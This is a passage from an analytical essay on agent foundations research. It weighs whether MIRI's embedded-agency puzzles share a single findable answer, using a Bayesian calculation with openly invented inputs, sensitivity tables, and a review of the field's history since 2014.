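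If Shah is right, these theories won't help much in building safe AI. But that could be true even if all the puzzles have one source and somebody finds it, so Shah's objection, unlike Ngo's, isn't a reason to doubt that there is a neat answer.

People in this debate also meant different things by an answer. As riceissa explains, some wanted only to be less confused about topics such as counterfactuals. Others wanted a theory precise enough to build an agent from scratch, or even to predict the behaviour of any agent, however it was built. Kosoy considers predicting arbitrary agents too ambitious, because no general method can work out what an arbitrary program will do. Wentworth is working toward such a theory and expects the problem to be solvable. Becoming less confused is a much easier goal, so two people who give different probabilities for "one findable answer" may have different kinds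 of answer in mind.

Ngo has since adopted a view very close to the realism of 2018. *Richard Ngo's Shortform* describes the principles of agency as "scale-free", so evidence from economics, sociology and politics can help people understand them. That also suggests a single theory of agency, though not obviously one about embeddedness.

### A list from one team

Much of this debate relies on puzzles that MIRI collected, so it matters how the list came about. In the comment under *Embedded Agents*, Garrabrant called the series a "refactoring" of MIRI's research, a programmer's word for reorganising code without changing what it does. Garrabrant added that it was no coincidence the problems were the same as before, because the people who first collected them had been paying attention to unsolved mysteries related to AI.

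The shared theme would be much better evidence if people outside the team had collected the puzzles earlier. Suppose an economist, a logician and a statistician had each listed the worst problems with the standard theory of rational choice in 2010, without consulting one another or thinking about embeddedness. If somebody later found embeddedness in every problem on all three lists, it would be hard to attribute that to chance.

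One small team with common interests chose most of the problems and also named the theme, which it had earlier called "naturalized agency". MIRI describes embedded agency as an organising theme behind "most, if not all, of our big curiosities". These are the team's own curiosities, so they exclude problems that didn't interest it, even any that would have broken the pattern.

One such problem is the St Petersburg paradox, a difficulty for expected utility theory. A casino tosses a coin until it lands heads and pays $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. Each possible ending adds $1 to the expected payoff, which is therefore infinite, yet hardly anyone would pay even $100 to play. The paradox would trouble Alexei, who is outside the world, as much as Emmy, who is inside it, and it isn't part of the series.

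Outsiders such as Nozick and Goodhart discovered several of the puzzles on the list without MIRI's theme in mind, which helps the case for a single answer. But MIRI's researchers picked these puzzles from the many in the literature on choice and knowledge. If their interest in embeddedness guided the choice, it makes little difference who discovered each puzzle.

### A calculation with invented numbers

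The likelihood ratio depends on what share of the puzzles the team might have listed would have had the theme even with separate sources. The figures here use the seven puzzles from the comparison of agents inside and outside their world, and again assume that puzzles with one source either all have the theme or all lack it. If all the puzzles the team might have listed had the theme anyway, the ratio is 1. If 83 per cent had it, the ratio is 0.83/0.83⁷, or about 3, and if 68 per cent had it, about 10. Counting seven is generous, since two of the puzzles depend on the same theorem and most kinds of Goodhart's law don't need an embedded agent.

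Suppose the prior odds of a single source are 1 to 9. If there is one source, suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that one insight would be enough, and if such an insight exists, a 40 per cent chance that people will find it within a few decades. All these inputs are invented, and only the arithmetic is reliable.

| Likelihood ratio | One source | One source, and one insight is enough | All that, and people find it |
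|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% | 2% |
| 3 | 25% | 13% | 5% |
| 10 | 53% | 26% | 11% |

In the middle row, for example, the odds rise from 1:9 to 3:9, which is a probability of 3/12, or 25 per cent. Multiplying this probability by 0.5 and 0.4 gives 5 per cent.

To see which input matters most, we can start from that 5 per cent and change one input at a time over a range that a reasonable person might defend:

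| Input | Range | Final probability |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | 1 to 10 | 2% to 11% |
| Prior odds of one source | 1:19 to 1:4 | 3% to 9% |
| Chance that one insight is enough | 30% to 80% | 3% to 8% |
| Chance that people find it | 10% to 80% | 1% to 10% |

The chance of finding the insight affects the estimate most, changing it about eightfold, because so little is known about that chance. The shared theme provides no evidence about it. The likelihood ratio has the next largest effect, changing the estimate fivefold, so it helps to know how the puzzles got onto the list.

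The optimistic argument still fails with a higher prior. Someone who starts with odds of 1 to 2 and uses a ratio of 3 should put the probability that the puzzles have a single source at 60 per cent, but the probability that they have one findable answer at only 12 per cent. With the original prior and a ratio of 10, the probability of one findable answer passes one half only for someone who is at least 95 per cent sure that one insight is enough and that people will find it.

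### What would change the estimate

The most informative test is whether a solution to one puzzle also works on another. With the likelihood ratios from the earlier example of such a test (10 for a success and 0.53 for a failure), a success would raise the probability of a single source from 25 to 77 per cent, and a failure would lower it to 15. Several more specific observations would also matter:

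- Someone develops a theory of logical counterfactuals for the five-and-ten problem, and it also explains when to trust a successor, with no extra assumptions. This would be strong evidence of a common source.
- Researchers write out all the puzzles as sets of clashing statements. Finding the same doubtful statement in most of the sets would raise the estimate a great deal. Finding only pairs of puzzles that share one, as Löb's theorem links two of them now, would lower it.
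- People who have never read MIRI's series draw up their own list of problems with the standard theory. If embeddedness runs through that list too, the likelihood ratio should go up.
- Separate repairs keep working. Logical induction already stops trolling without solving the five-and-ten problem, and each further repair of this kind would make a single source less likely.

One commenter on *We are confused about agency* wanted to understand agency as clearly as a nuclear engineer understands a power plant. The engineer can predict how much energy and radiation the plant will produce and can prepare for its failures. A theory that made similarly quantitative predictions about many kinds of agent would be strong evidence that someone had found the right concepts.

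People's success in building AI systems without such a theory is much weaker evidence either way. Judging by machine learning so far, Wyeth suspects that people could build self-improving agents with very little theory. Even then, there could be an answer that builders didn't need, just as farmers bred better cattle for thousands of years before anyone understood heredity.

### The record since 2014

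MIRI set out these problems as a research programme around 2014. Five broad proposals followed, from reflective oracles in 2015 to the work on natural latents in 2025, mostly from a small number of people. Demski and Garrabrant published their account of the whole cluster in 2018 and revised it substantially in August 2020.

The effort has since spread across several groups. MIRI now concentrates on informing the public about AI risk, and in August 2024 Demski announced that he was leaving MIRI and looking for funding. *Agent Foundations*, an index of posts on the forum LessWrong, lists conferences at Carnegie Mellon University in 2025 and 2026, the proceedings of the ILIAD conference, and the Dovetail fellowship for newcomers. In July 2026 Wyeth helped announce a new organisation, AIXI Labs. Several groups with different approaches are more likely than a single team to notice if embeddedness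 is the wrong theme.

No one has found one answer to all the puzzles in twelve years, which should lower the estimate, but not by much. If a findable insight existed, a field this small might have had a 30 per cent chance of finding it by now. In that case, not finding it multiplies the odds by 0.7, which lowers an estimate of 5 per cent to about 3.6 per cent. If the chance of finding it by now had been 80 per cent, the estimate would fall to about 1 per cent.

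It may also be hard to tell when someone has found the answer. *Agent foundations* (Altair, 2025) describes the field as not really mathematics and not really science. Scientists test a theory by its predictions, while mathematicians derive theorems from axioms that need not describe anything real. A theory of agents has to describe real agents, but few of the results predict anything observable. One researcher reports correctly predicting that language models would be fairly good, without special training, at continuing sequences produced by random programs. This connects AIXI's idealised way of learning to real systems, but it doesn't show that the puzzles have one source.

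AI systems that do research mathematics could make an insight easier to find. One group that works on abstraction thinks AI may eventually speed up its research, but says this makes almost no difference to its present decisions. AI would probably help most once somebody has a candidate idea. For logical induction, people first had to think of the criterion, and then had to prove that ten further properties follow from it. If AI can do such proofs quickly, researchers can find out much sooner which puzzles a new idea settles, and will spend days instead of years on a wrong one. AI's help in choosing the definition is harder to predict, because a proof checker can confirm that a theorem follows from a definition of an agent but not that the definition is a good one.

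Even if AI were certain to find any insight that exists, the 5 per cent in the middle row would rise only to 12.5 per cent. The remaining doubt is whether the puzzles have one source and whether one insight would be enough. Faster research can answer both questions, but it doesn't make either answer more likely to be yes.
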